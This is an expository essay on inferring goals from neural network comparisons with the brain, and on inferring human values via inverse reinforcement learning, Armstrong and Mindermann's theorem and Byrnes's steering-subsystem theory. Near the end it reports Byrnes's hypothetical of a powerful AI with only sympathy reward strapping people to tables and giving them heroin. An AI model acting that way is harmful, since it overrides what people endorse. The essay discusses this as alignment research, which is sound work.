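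One model represents a few cell types that provide input to the fly's motion detectors. Researchers optimised it to estimate the velocity or direction of moving scenes. Like the fly, it developed separate channels for brightening and dimming, and the delays between its inputs were similar to those in the real circuit. It matched the fly best when the researchers added a lot of noise during training. The match is impressive because engineers would not have predicted all these features from the task alone.

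But the argument starts by assuming that the circuit estimates motion. To infer the objective itself, we need to know how often other objectives would produce the same features. Suppose a network trained to categorise objects has a 90% chance of scoring high on similarity to the ventral stream if the stream is for categorising, and an 85% chance if it is for something else. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so a high score should hardly change our minds. The similarity must also come from the task, not from the training images or the network's setup.

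### Different objectives with similar scores

The early networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. Infants learn to see without so many labels, and *self-supervised* networks learn without any. In one common method, a computer cuts two overlapping pieces from each photograph and may change their colours. The loss is low if the network produces similar outputs for two pieces of the same photograph and different outputs for pieces of different photographs.

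In 2021, Chengxu Zhuang, Yamins and colleagues found that the best self-supervised networks predicted the responses of neurons in the macaque's ventral stream at least as well as supervised ones. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022), Talia Konkle and George Alvarez reported a similar result using human brain scans. Their network learned to tell individual images apart, yet images of the same kind of object ended up with similar representations. They suggested that the immediate goal of the ventral stream may be to form distinctive, compressed descriptions of what we see, and that categories emerge as a result.

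*Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports on networks trained with computer-generated pictures to estimate properties such as an object's position and orientation. These networks predicted the ventral stream's activity about as well as networks trained to classify objects into hundreds of categories, even though researchers once called the ventral stream the "what" pathway. For every task, their predictions stopped improving at about a million training images.

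The results of larger comparisons are slightly more complicated. In *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021), Conwell, Prince and colleagues tested 72 networks against 16 regions of the human visual system. Very different architectures fitted the brain about equally well, but the training task made a difference. Networks trained on categorisation or self-supervised learning generally fitted better than the others. In a 2024 study of 224 networks, Conwell and colleagues tried to vary one factor at a time. Networks with different architectures or objectives predicted the brain almost equally well when the other factors stayed the same. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

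Training a network on more images does not necessarily make it better at predicting neurons. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024), networks trained on ImageNet predicted neurons better than networks of the same architecture trained on other collections, including one of 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Someone who compared an ImageNet network with an Instagram network might easily mistake this effect of the training images for an effect of the objective.

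Rosa Cao and Yamins have argued that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that both succeed at a hard task are likely to be alike. This is a good reason to expect networks to resemble brains, but different hard tasks may also require many of the same features, which would help explain why such different networks give similar results. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions (patterns of activity across a network's units) in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions most like those in human brains were the ones that recurred in many networks, whatever their task. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

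If the networks resemble the brain mostly in features that almost any visual task would produce, we can't infer from the similarity which task produced those features in the brain. The similarity is some evidence that the ventral stream serves many purposes, as Berke and colleagues would expect for animals with many goals, but a system with a single hard goal might need the same features.

*High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a language model is given written descriptions of photographs, its activity can be used to predict how people's visual cortex responds to the photographs themselves. This doesn't show that language shaped human vision, because *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2024) found that language models also predict visual activity in macaques, which have no language. Descriptions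 of photographs mention people, animals and places, which matter to monkeys too.

### Predicting the next word

Research on language led to a similar dispute. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people who were reading or listening to language. In one set of recordings, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that could be predicted given the noise. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, while performance on other language tests was not related to how well they predicted brain activity. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes the brain's language system.

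Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth tested a rival explanation by comparing representations learned by predicting the next word with representations learned by translating German into English, as Mineault and colleagues recount. Both were equally good at predicting monolingual English speakers' brain responses to podcasts, although the listeners' brains were presumably not translating from German. Antonello and Huth concluded that next-word prediction is "simply one way out of many to discover useful linguistic features". They also found that, within a language model, the layers best at predicting the next word were not the best at predicting brain responses.

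This undermines the inference from the scores, but not the idea that brains predict words, which has separate evidence. Scalp electrodes have long picked up a larger response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears if the word is unexpected, as in "he spread the warm bread with socks". The response shows that listeners' brains are sensitive to what is likely to come next. It doesn't show that prediction is the objective that shaped their language areas, since someone who wanted only to understand a speaker would also benefit from guessing ahead.

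The scores may be too high. Brain activity measured by a scanner changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences in the same passage produce similar responses. If researchers split sentences at random into a fitting set and a test set, many test sentences will have neighbours in the fitting set. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed that with such random splits, a simple model that encoded only closeness in time could outperform large language models on data Schrimpf's group had used.

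### Grid cells and the choice of a target

A *grid cell* fires when a rat is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2005, Edvard Moser, May-Britt Moser and colleagues described these cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. A popular theory is that they help with *path integration*, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements.

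In 2018, *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* and a separate paper by Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind both reported grid-like units in networks trained to track their position. The networks had not been explicitly trained to form grids, so the results looked like strong support for the theory that grid cells help animals track their position.

A researcher who trains a network to track position has to decide what the network should output. It could output two coordinates, or the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which fires around one spot. Each simulated cell's response could be a simple bump, highest at the spot and fading with distance, or a bump with a ring of inhibition around it. The second shape is called a difference of Gaussians and is much like the filter in Marr's theory of edge detection.

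In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of networks to track their position, varying the training settings and how the target output represented position. Most networks learned the task, but few developed grids. Training them to output coordinates or simple bumps of activity generally did not produce grids, while bumps with inhibitory rings did under suitable settings. The spacing of the grid depended on the bump width the researchers had chosen. They concluded that such details could matter more than the task.

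This has a mathematical explanation. A bump with an inhibitory ring favours waves of one length, and adding three such waves, with their directions 60 degrees apart, gives a triangular pattern of peaks. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked out much of this theory earlier, replied that grids appear in exactly the conditions where the theory predicts them. Both sides may be right. The result is predictable, but the prediction depends on the form of the target as well as the task, and programmers chose the target for the networks, which is not how a rat's brain got its own.

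*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) gives a more hopeful account. It reviews models that reward an efficient code for position. Efficiency alone can produce triangular grids, but their axes point in different directions. When researchers also require path integration, the grids line up with one another, as they do within a group of real grid cells. This alignment is better evidence for path integration than the existence of grids, because it appears when researchers add that requirement. The review also notes that no trained model has been reported to integrate movements using the combined grid and direction cells that purely mechanistic models rely on.

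Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on tasks that had nothing to do with space. They took this as a sign that grids are an effective way to represent many things. If so, finding a grid is weak evidence of the grid's purpose.

### Six flat years of Brain-Scores

If a model's score rose as its objective got closer to the brain's, researchers could find the brain's objective by trial and error, keeping each change that improved the score. In their 2024 review, Mineault and colleagues plotted visual Brain-Scores on nine datasets in the order the models were submitted. The scores had been flat for six years, while most machine learning benchmarks go from difficult to nearly solved in less time. Larger networks scored only modestly higher, and image classifiers had become less like brains as they became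 more accurate.

The review concludes that these comparisons suffer from a "lack of identifiability", so researchers cannot use them to work out which objectives the brain has. It gives several possible reasons. Most of the models came from engineers and may be too similar to one another. The scores distinguish poorly between objectives and are noisy, and apparently harmless changes in how researchers calculate them can alter which model ranks first.

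In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio (Marr's former collaborator) and Brian Cheung tested whether a score would identify the right model if somebody submitted it. Networks with markedly different architectures scored similarly on recordings from macaques, with a standard deviation of less than 0.03. The researchers then replaced the brain with artificial networks whose designs they knew, much as Jonas and Kording had replaced it with a microprocessor. The usual methods did not reliably identify the correct design, and the results depended heavily on which images the researchers used.

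Some features also count for more than they should when networks are compared with brains. *Representation Biases* (2026) explains that networks tend to represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, even when they use both. Suppose a network computes both an object's colour and whether it could hold water, and most of its activity varies with colour. A brain region that responds only to colour might then seem very similar to the network, although it lacks the more interesting ability to detect whether an object could hold water.

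Researchers can also get a network to match the brain without training it on an everyday task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) trained new networks directly on people's brain responses to photographs. Each network learned to predict the responses of one region, such as the visual word form area. That was the network's only objective, and it is plainly not the region's own. Comparing these networks with task-trained ones would be unfair, because task-trained networks do not learn from brain data. But the result shows that a network's score for matching the brain measures how well one set of activities predicts another.

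By late 2026, the models being compared with the brain included ones that handle several kinds of input, such as pictures, sound and text. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) compares seven of these models across 1,000 areas of the human cortex. It ranks them in nearly the same order for each of four participants, with an average rank correlation of 0.958, so noise is not always a serious problem. But large commercial and research models differ in size, training data, architecture and objective all at once, and a stable ranking doesn't show which difference mattered. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) says it is still an open question which factors lead networks to share the features that align best with brains.

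### Images that separate the models

When two models make the same predictions for ordinary photographs, we can't find out which is right by showing people more such photographs. In 2020, Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte took pairs of networks that recognised handwritten digits and adjusted an image until the networks disagreed about it. One might classify it with high confidence as a 3, and the other with high confidence as a 7. They then asked people which digit they saw. Networks that had learned what each digit tends to look like matched people's judgments better than most networks that had learned only to attach labels, although none matched them completely. The experiment could therefore distinguish between objectives that ordinary test images do not separate.

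In a *closed-loop* experiment, a computer shows an animal images, measures a cell's response, and alters the images to make the cell fire more. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes one such experiment, which used two image generators at once. One produced textures without coherent objects, and the other produced realistic objects. Cells in the earlier areas, V1 and V4, responded better to the textures. Cells in posterior IT responded well to both, but favoured textures at first and object features later.

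A successful model of these cells would have to reproduce the change over time. The scoring method above can hide the change because it averages each response over a tenth of a second, so two networks might get the same score even if only one of them changed from textures to objects.

Mineault and colleagues recommend more experiments like this, along with benchmarks built to tell models apart. They also want researchers to try objectives that engineers rarely use, in many combinations. An abstract from a 2024 Vision Sciences Society session, *Object Recognition*, describes a platform for doing so, which trains one standard architecture with many objectives and image sets so that researchers can search for the combination that best matches primate vision.

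### Objectives that the comparisons can exclude

Training networks on tasks may rule out some candidates for the brain's objective, even if it cannot identify the right one. Critics have complained that task-trained networks fail to account for many findings in psychology. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, reply that each network expresses a particular hypothesis, and that the field makes progress through the failures of particular networks.

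*Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* examines regions of the human brain that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. Networks with the same architecture predicted these regions' responses better when trained on many kinds of picture than when trained only on faces, and training of any kind was much better than random weights. This counts against the idea that the response patterns could come from architecture alone, or from learning about faces alone. It doesn't rule out that the face region is for recognising faces, because the test images also included other things.

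*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* uses objects that look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug. The researchers trained one network to group these objects with animals and another to group them with ordinary objects. They compared each network with the front part of the ventral temporal cortex by checking whether both treated the same pairs of images as similar. The correlation was 0.18 for the animal-biased network, 0.11 for the object-biased one and 0.08 for a standard ImageNet network. These correlations are low, but the differences were statistically reliable across 16 people.

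Other research has compared objectives for different parts of the visual system. According to the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), networks trained on three-dimensional tasks predict a different part of the visual cortex from those trained on two-dimensional tasks. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* used such differences to map functions across the cortex. It found that networks trained on tasks involving three-dimensional layout best predicted the dorsal stream, while those trained on tasks involving the identity of objects and scenes best predicted the ventral stream. According to *STSBench* (2026), Patrick Mineault and colleagues had earlier concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating one's own motion, because a network trained to do this predicted its neurons' responses better than networks trained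 to recognise actions.

| Region | Training that predicted it better | Training that predicted it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Human face, body and place regions | Many kinds of picture | Faces only, or no training |
| Front of the human ventral temporal cortex | Grouping animal-shaped objects with animals | Grouping them with ordinary objects |
| Motion areas of the macaque dorsal stream | Estimating self-motion | Recognising actions |

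Each comparison rules out an objective only in combination with a particular architecture, set of images and training method. In the dorsal stream study, the network trained on self-motion also differed from the other networks in its architecture and training videos. Action recognition might have done better with the same architecture and videos. The comparison of face networks is cleaner because the architecture stayed the same. The comparisons also cover only the objectives that researchers tested. An untested task, such as catching prey or avoiding branches, could do better than self-motion.

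Even a precise mathematical prediction can fail without ruling out an objective. Clark and Fitzgerald discuss a theory of the best way to estimate velocity from noisy signals. With little noise, the best method is close to dividing how fast brightness changes over time by how steeply it changes across space. If brightness changes by 20 units per second at one point and by 2 units per degree across the scene, the image is moving at 10 degrees per second. With a lot of noise, a better method is to delay the signal from one of two neighbouring points and multiply it by the signal from the other. When a spot passes the first point and then the second, delaying the first signal makes the two coincide.

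The two methods would make cells respond differently to moving stripes of various widths. In 2004, physiologists tested this in flies and found that the cells continued to behave as though they were multiplying delayed signals, even when the stripes were bright and clear. This rules out the switch between methods that the theory requires. But the circuit could still be for estimating velocity. Clark and Fitzgerald suggest that a circuit able to switch may be hard to evolve. Or natural scenes may vary so much, and add so much uncertainty, that a fly outside the laboratory never encounters the conditions in which switching would help.

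## From the brain's objectives to what a person values

Some researchers hope to learn what people value from models of their brains, partly so that engineers can build AI systems that respect those values. But people can have a craving and wish they didn't. Even if researchers find out what every circuit in someone's brain is for, they will still have to decide which of those objectives the person would want other people or machines to help with.

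### A dieter and a glass of lemonade

A woman who is trying to lose weight goes to a party, and a friend offers her a glass of lemonade. If we ask what her goal is, we could mean any of four things:

| Sense of "goal" | In this case | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| What selection favoured | Getting enough energy when food was often scarce | How our ancestors lived, and how related species differ |
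| What a circuit's reward signal tracks | Sweetness on the tongue, or calories in the gut | Recordings from the circuit and experiments on it |
| What she wants now | The lemonade | What she reaches for and what she says |
| What she endorses on reflection | Keeping to her diet | What she says after thinking it over with the relevant facts |

Even if a biologist is right that getting energy is the selected-effect function of our appetite for sweet food, we still don't know what the reward signal responds to. When nearly everything sweet contained calories, an animal could eat well whether its brain rewarded the taste or the calories. Artificial sweeteners provide the taste without the calories. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues reported that mice unable to taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water, but not water with a calorie-free sweetener. Mineault and colleagues describe food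 reward as a mixture in which the brain senses calories and fat inside the body and may also learn to value the tastes and smells that predict them.

A neuroscientist who knew exactly what the signal tracks would still not know what selection favoured, since nicotine also acts on reward circuits, and they did not evolve to make people smoke. She also would not know whether the dieter wants this particular lemonade, because the dieter may have already drunk three glasses or seen a wasp in the jug.

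We can't infer what she endorses from what she wants now, either. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts with the same craving, one of whom is happy to have it while the other wishes it would go away. They might behave identically. We also can't assume that the more austere wish is always the deeper one. After some thought, the dieter might conclude that she started dieting only because her sister nagged her, and that she would rather enjoy the party.

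Evolution can help explain such conflicts, but it doesn't settle them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) treats our taste for refined sugar as an evolved drive that no longer suits its surroundings. Its other example is caribou, which time their migration by day length, although the plants they eat respond to temperature and now grow at a different time. This kind of mismatch explains why sugar is so hard to resist, but the dieter's reason for resisting it may have nothing to do with leaving more descendants. Contraception defeats what selection favoured even more thoroughly than lemonade does, and many people who use it endorse it without reservation.

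### Any reward function fits any behaviour

We could try to infer what the dieter values from what she does, ignoring evolution and neurons, as in inverse reinforcement learning. This method usually assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random error, but people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about a person's values without knowing how rational that person is.

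They split a person into two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. The *planner*, *p*, is the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and blunders. Her *policy*, π, is the complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if

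$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* makes them compatible, meaning that *p*(*R*) = π. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives, so the dieter's behaviour is compatible with a desire for health, a desire for lemonade, or a desire to be as thirsty as possible.

Imagine that she drinks lemonade when her friends are drinking it and water when she is alone. A sympathetic observer might think that she values her health but gives in to company. Here is that explanation with four others that fit equally well:

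| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Water 1, lemonade 0 | Picks the higher reward when alone, but drinks lemonade with friends |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Drinks lemonade with friends and water alone, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for the alternative | Picks the higher immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for the alternative | Picks the lower immediate reward |
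| Sign-flipped | Water −1, lemonade 0 | Picks the lower reward when alone, but drinks lemonade with friends |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. If the indifferent pair is right, nothing matters to her. If the greedy pair is right, she has never made a mistake. If the anti-greedy pair is right, everything she has done was a mistake.

The sign-flipped pair is more disturbing because it comes from the sympathetic one. For any planner *p*, we can define an opposite planner, −*p*, which treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Giving the opposite planner the opposite rewards brings us back to where we started:

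$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

On this account, the dieter wants to damage her health but is so bad at getting what she wants that she usually drinks water. This sounds absurd, but it predicts everything she does just as well as the sympathetic account does.

Researchers already knew of two less serious ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward changes neither the best behaviour nor the order of the person's preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. Two different reward functions can also favour the same behaviour in one environment, as with the driver whose quickest route burns the least fuel. Watching an ideally rational driver on enough different roads would resolve this second ambiguity. More observation would not help with the dieter, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

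This could be a serious problem for someone who wants to help her. *Regret* is the difference between the reward she could have had and the reward she gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. An assistant that can't rule out any reward function therefore can't guarantee less regret than that.

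### Why simplicity does not pick the sensible pair

Most people would reply that the sympathetic explanation is simply more natural. Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the data and prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the rule does not help here. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument goes like this:

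1. Running a planner on a reward function gives the policy. A program for a compatible pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program for the policy likewise needs only a short addition to become a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, the addition amounts to "ignore the rewards and do this". The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
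3. A sensible pair must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. The policy does not contain this information, so a sensible pair is probably longer.
4. Turning a sensible pair into its sign-flipped version takes only two minus signs, so the two have almost the same length.

Under a standard version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's initial probability, so a sensible pair 100 bits longer than the indifferent pair starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. Observing her behaviour cannot change this ratio, because the two pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

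The claim that sensible pairs are longer is a conjecture, though Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons for it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete policy would include what someone pays for chocolate after thinking of a high number and after thinking of a low one, but not which price, if either, reflects what the chocolate is worth to her. People also disagree about what is rational. When Slovic and Tversky asked participants about a puzzle involving gambles, the participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A sensible pair has to include an answer to all such questions.

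The proofs also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol and every other pair is very long, but they would first need to know which pair was sensible.

The argument shows that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to infer what people value, though the task is not hopeless. We also need a *normative assumption*, an assumption about the person's values or rationality that observing her cannot supply. For example, we might assume that if the dieter sincerely regrets the lemonade the next morning, drinking it was a mistake. Even if an observer finds out that she regrets it, no observation establishes that she is a better judge in the morning than she was at the party.

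Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further premises. They also point out that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some normative assumptions. Once we have made a few of these assumptions, we may be able to learn the rest from data.

Some existing methods make such assumptions implicitly. Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that people buy what they want. This often works well enough, but a chess player who blunders away her queen did not want to lose it. Other researchers explain biases as a sensible use of limited brainpower in the environment where we evolved, much as John Anderson did with forgetting. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach could in theory tell us what human planners are like, but would be extremely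 difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they flatly deny.

### Opening the black box

The theorem is about behaviour, but neuroscientists can also study what happens in the brain. If they traced the dieter's decision and found signals for taste, health and company competing to control it, they could reject the indifferent planner as a description of how her brain works. They would still have to decide whether the signal for company was part of what she wants or a pressure that distorts her choices.

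Stuart Armstrong later extended the argument to an agent's internal workings. He distinguished several kinds of access we might have:

- **Black-box access.** We can put the agent in any situation and see what it does, which eventually gives us its whole policy.
- **White-box access.** We can follow the agent's algorithm step by step and see which parts affect which others, but nothing tells us what the parts mean.
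- **Structured white-box access.** We have the algorithm with labels on its parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

We could know a person's policy completely without knowing which algorithm produces it. Many algorithms produce the same policy, if only because a programmer can always add steps that don't change the result. Even if we knew the algorithm, many sets of labels would fit it. In a diagram where observations feed into two boxes, and both boxes feed into a third that chooses an action, we could call the first box "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, without changing the arrows.

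We could also move the boundaries between the boxes. If the action selector includes almost the whole agent, the preferences have almost no effect on what the agent does, and we are back to the indifferent planner. If we expand the preferences instead, we get something like the greedy pair.

Armstrong's remedy is to say more about what the labels mean. For example, we could require preferences to change more slowly than beliefs. This reasonable requirement handles part of the dieter's case well. If she reads that the lemonade contains no sugar, her belief about it changes at once and her wish to lose weight stays the same. But her desire for a drink may vanish within minutes, while her belief that sugar is fattening lasts for decades. The requirement therefore favours what she endorses on reflection over what she wants now, which may be right but is a choice about which kind of goal matters.

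Armstrong's kinds of access can be read as resembling Marr's levels, though he doesn't make the comparison himself. Black-box access reveals the computed function, which is the *what* of Marr's computational level, and white-box access reveals the algorithmic level. A label such as "preferences" is closer to Marr's *why*, because it implies a standard by which the agent can fail. Marr's computational level would then combine the function, which is the easiest part to find by observing behavior, with a purpose that can't be found that way. The match is not exact, since an edge detector can have a task without preferring anything.

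Critics have objected that we might be able to identify preferences using Occam's razor after all, because they make descriptions shorter, just as reusing a procedure makes a program shorter. For example, someone who describes a hockey team by listing its movements has to start again when the teams change ends, but someone who knows the players want the puck in the other team's net does not. Armstrong replied that the simplest way to divide up an agent is unlikely to separate its preferences from everything else.

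The hockey example is a good reason to expect the shortest description of a team's behaviour to contain something like a goal. The theorem's objection to Occam's razor still applies, because the indifferent planner can contain that whole description, goal included, and still have a reward function of zero. But the example suggests looking inside the description for a part that works like a goal. Armstrong accepts that whether we would find one is partly an empirical question. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, a few assumptions about preferences would let an algorithm divide a human brain into plausible parts. In the pessimistic scenario, our beliefs, biases and preferences are too entangled to separate, even with many examples.

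A more fundamental objection is that preferences might not be part of the algorithm. A family can have an average age without anyone in it being that age or calculating it. The dieter's preference for health might likewise be something an onlooker works out from her habits, her memories and a promise to her doctor, rather than a distinct part of her brain. Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way in which we interpret one another, but thinks they might still be a natural way to describe a person. If so, a complete brain map could supply everything the onlooker needs to work out her preferences except the rule for doing it.

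### Reward functions in the brain

In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues consider how researchers might find the brain's reward functions. They point out that, unlike a typical computer simulation, the brain produces its own rewards, and it has many kinds, including food, sleep, affection and parental care. Most fade as we get more of them. Water stops being rewarding once we are no longer thirsty, but the reward from food never fades completely, perhaps because we can store the surplus as fat. Rewards also change over a lifetime, so even one person doesn't have a fixed reward function.

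Comparing brains with task-trained networks is one way to look for objectives, but flat Brain-Scores give little reason to rely on it alone. The roadmap describes three others that deal with rewards more directly:

- **Trace the circuits.** Researchers could map the connections into dopamine neurons and combine the maps with genetic and behavioural studies, starting with flies and mice.
- **Work backwards from prediction errors.** Dopamine neurons seem to signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.
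- **Combine behaviour with brain data.** Inverse reinforcement learning could use recordings from the reward system as well as the animal's choices.

Working backwards from prediction errors sounds almost like reading a reward off a dial. In a standard model of learning, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here *r* is the reward, *V* is the total future reward the brain expects, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Anyone who knows δ, γ and both values of *V* can solve for *r*.

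The errors alone are not enough to determine the reward, however. Suppose the dieter takes a sip of lemonade and expects no further reward, so *V*(next) is zero. If her dopamine neurons signal no error, the sip might have been worth 1 when her brain expected 1, or 5 when it expected 5. Researchers could get round this by giving her a completely unexpected sip, so that *V*(now) is close to zero and the error is close to the reward. Mineault and colleagues warn that real dopamine signals are more complicated, because they vary between neurons, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time.

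This work assumes that parts of the brain learn in order to obtain reward, and that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting it. There is strong evidence that many dopamine neurons behave this way, including those that respond to errors in a songbird's song. If the method worked perfectly, it would reveal what the reward signal tracks and might help explain what the dieter wants now, but it would not show whether she endorses wanting it.

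Mineault and colleagues would screen human reward functions and discard those that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. They also say that the right values for an AI system may differ from ours. These precautions are sensible, but the screening needs a normative assumption about which rewards are good, and the size of a dopamine response does not provide one. If the standard turned out to be another reward in the brain, such as the pleasure of behaving well, we would still need a reason to let it overrule the others.

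They call the approach promising but list serious obstacles. The first is that it is hard to identify a unique loss function from the data. Inverse reinforcement learning works only for small problems, under assumptions that probably don't hold for people. Outside songbirds, flies and some rodent behaviour, there is little evidence about how brains represent their internal rewards. They hope that adding brain data will make the method less dependent on assumptions about rationality. It could certainly help with the planner. For instance, recordings might show that the dieter expected the lemonade to taste much better than it did. We could then treat her choice as the result of a mistaken prediction, provided we assume that she wanted it for the taste.

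### Byrnes and the steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks we should look for human goals in a fairly small part of the brain. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, and a *steering subsystem*, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. By his rough estimate, 96% of the brain learns from scratch during a person's life. The steering subsystem follows rules largely specified by the genome, and it sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

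*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, which credits Byrnes with inspiring its version of this division, offers some physical evidence for it. Recent atlases of the mouse brain found the greatest variety of nerve cells in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more cells than these regions but repeats much the same types throughout. We would expect this if evolution wrote many specific rules into the deep regions and built the cortex as a general-purpose learner. Stimulating particular groups of deep cells can make a rodent thirsty or itchy, and stimulating the hypothalamus has made human patients feel shame.

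The variety of cells is weaker evidence for a reward function than the stimulation experiments. The brainstem also controls swallowing, which requires coordinating dozens of muscles and keeping food out of the airway. It might need many specialised cells for jobs like this even if it sent no rewards to the cortex.

Byrnes's theory also has to explain how fixed rules can respond to things our ancestors never encountered. The genome can't contain a rule about lemonade at a party, or about embarrassing yourself in front of a famous scientist. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of his proposal, calls this a "symbol grounding problem". The cortex learns its concepts during life, and those concepts have no labels that the steering subsystem could read.

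Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, uses spiders to explain Byrnes's solution in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. When something small and dark scuttles towards you, an innate visual system detects it and makes you flinch. Another set of cells, which Byrnes calls a *Thought Assessor*, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch. The cells that represent spiders help it make this prediction. Eventually the word "spider" alone triggers the Thought Assessor, although the genome contains nothing about words.

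The same process might attach shame or pride to the dieter's idea of herself as someone who keeps her promises. Byrnes could then explain why the lemonade attracts her and why she feels proud when she refuses it. But he thinks all human goals ultimately come from innate circuits in the steering subsystem. The craving and the pride therefore have the same kind of origin, so their origin gives us no reason to favor one over the other.

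Byrnes starts from the premise that the brain's steering subsystem is for setting an animal's goals and the learning subsystem is for pursuing them. He wants to understand the drives behind compassion and morality so that engineers can build modified versions of those drives into future brain-like AI systems. In notes published in July 2026, he focused on two of these drives. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to think that other people are happy. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant to think that they approve of us, and it can grow into pride in acting well when nobody is watching.

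He worries that a powerful AI with only sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval reward could counteract this by making the AI care about people's wishes and about what kind of agent it is. He would leave out bloodlust and teenage angst, and he does not assume that the best design will resemble a human. His favourite plan in the notes is an AI that takes pride in finding the truth and telling people about it. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives he knows of are worse.

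The heroin example shows where the normative assumption comes in. Everyone on the tables might be getting as much reward as a human brain can register. Byrnes rejects this future because he thinks people who want ordinary lives should be able to have them, and he expects most of us to agree, as we probably would. But he is appealing to what people endorse on reflection, and his theory of the steering subsystem does not imply that this should take priority over how much pleasure they feel.

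### Marblestone's case for a map

Marblestone thinks Byrnes is broadly right, and that neuroscientists need much better maps of the brain to check. In an essay for Asterisk magazine, he explains why the steering subsystem can't simply reward survival and reproduction. An animal that had to learn from such rewards would die or fail to mate before it learned anything useful. Evolution instead provided intermediate rewards for things like warmth, play and exploration. This is another reason to distinguish what selection favoured from what a circuit tracks, because the circuit works only if it tracks something that happens before the animal dies or reproduces.

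In IFP's *mapping the brain for alignment* (2025), Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who heads the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio, asked the US government for $150 million over five years to map every cell and connection in five small mammal brains. Two would come from a male and a female mouse. The others would come from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in a highly cooperative colony. Researchers could then compare the brains to look for circuits that vary with the animals' social instincts.

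Comparing species would make the maps much more informative. If a connection appeared in voles but not in mice, it might belong to a circuit involved in pair bonding, and researchers could then block it and see whether the voles still formed pairs. The plan does not depend on inferring a circuit's purpose from a single wiring diagram, which would risk the problems Jonas and Kording had with their microprocessor.

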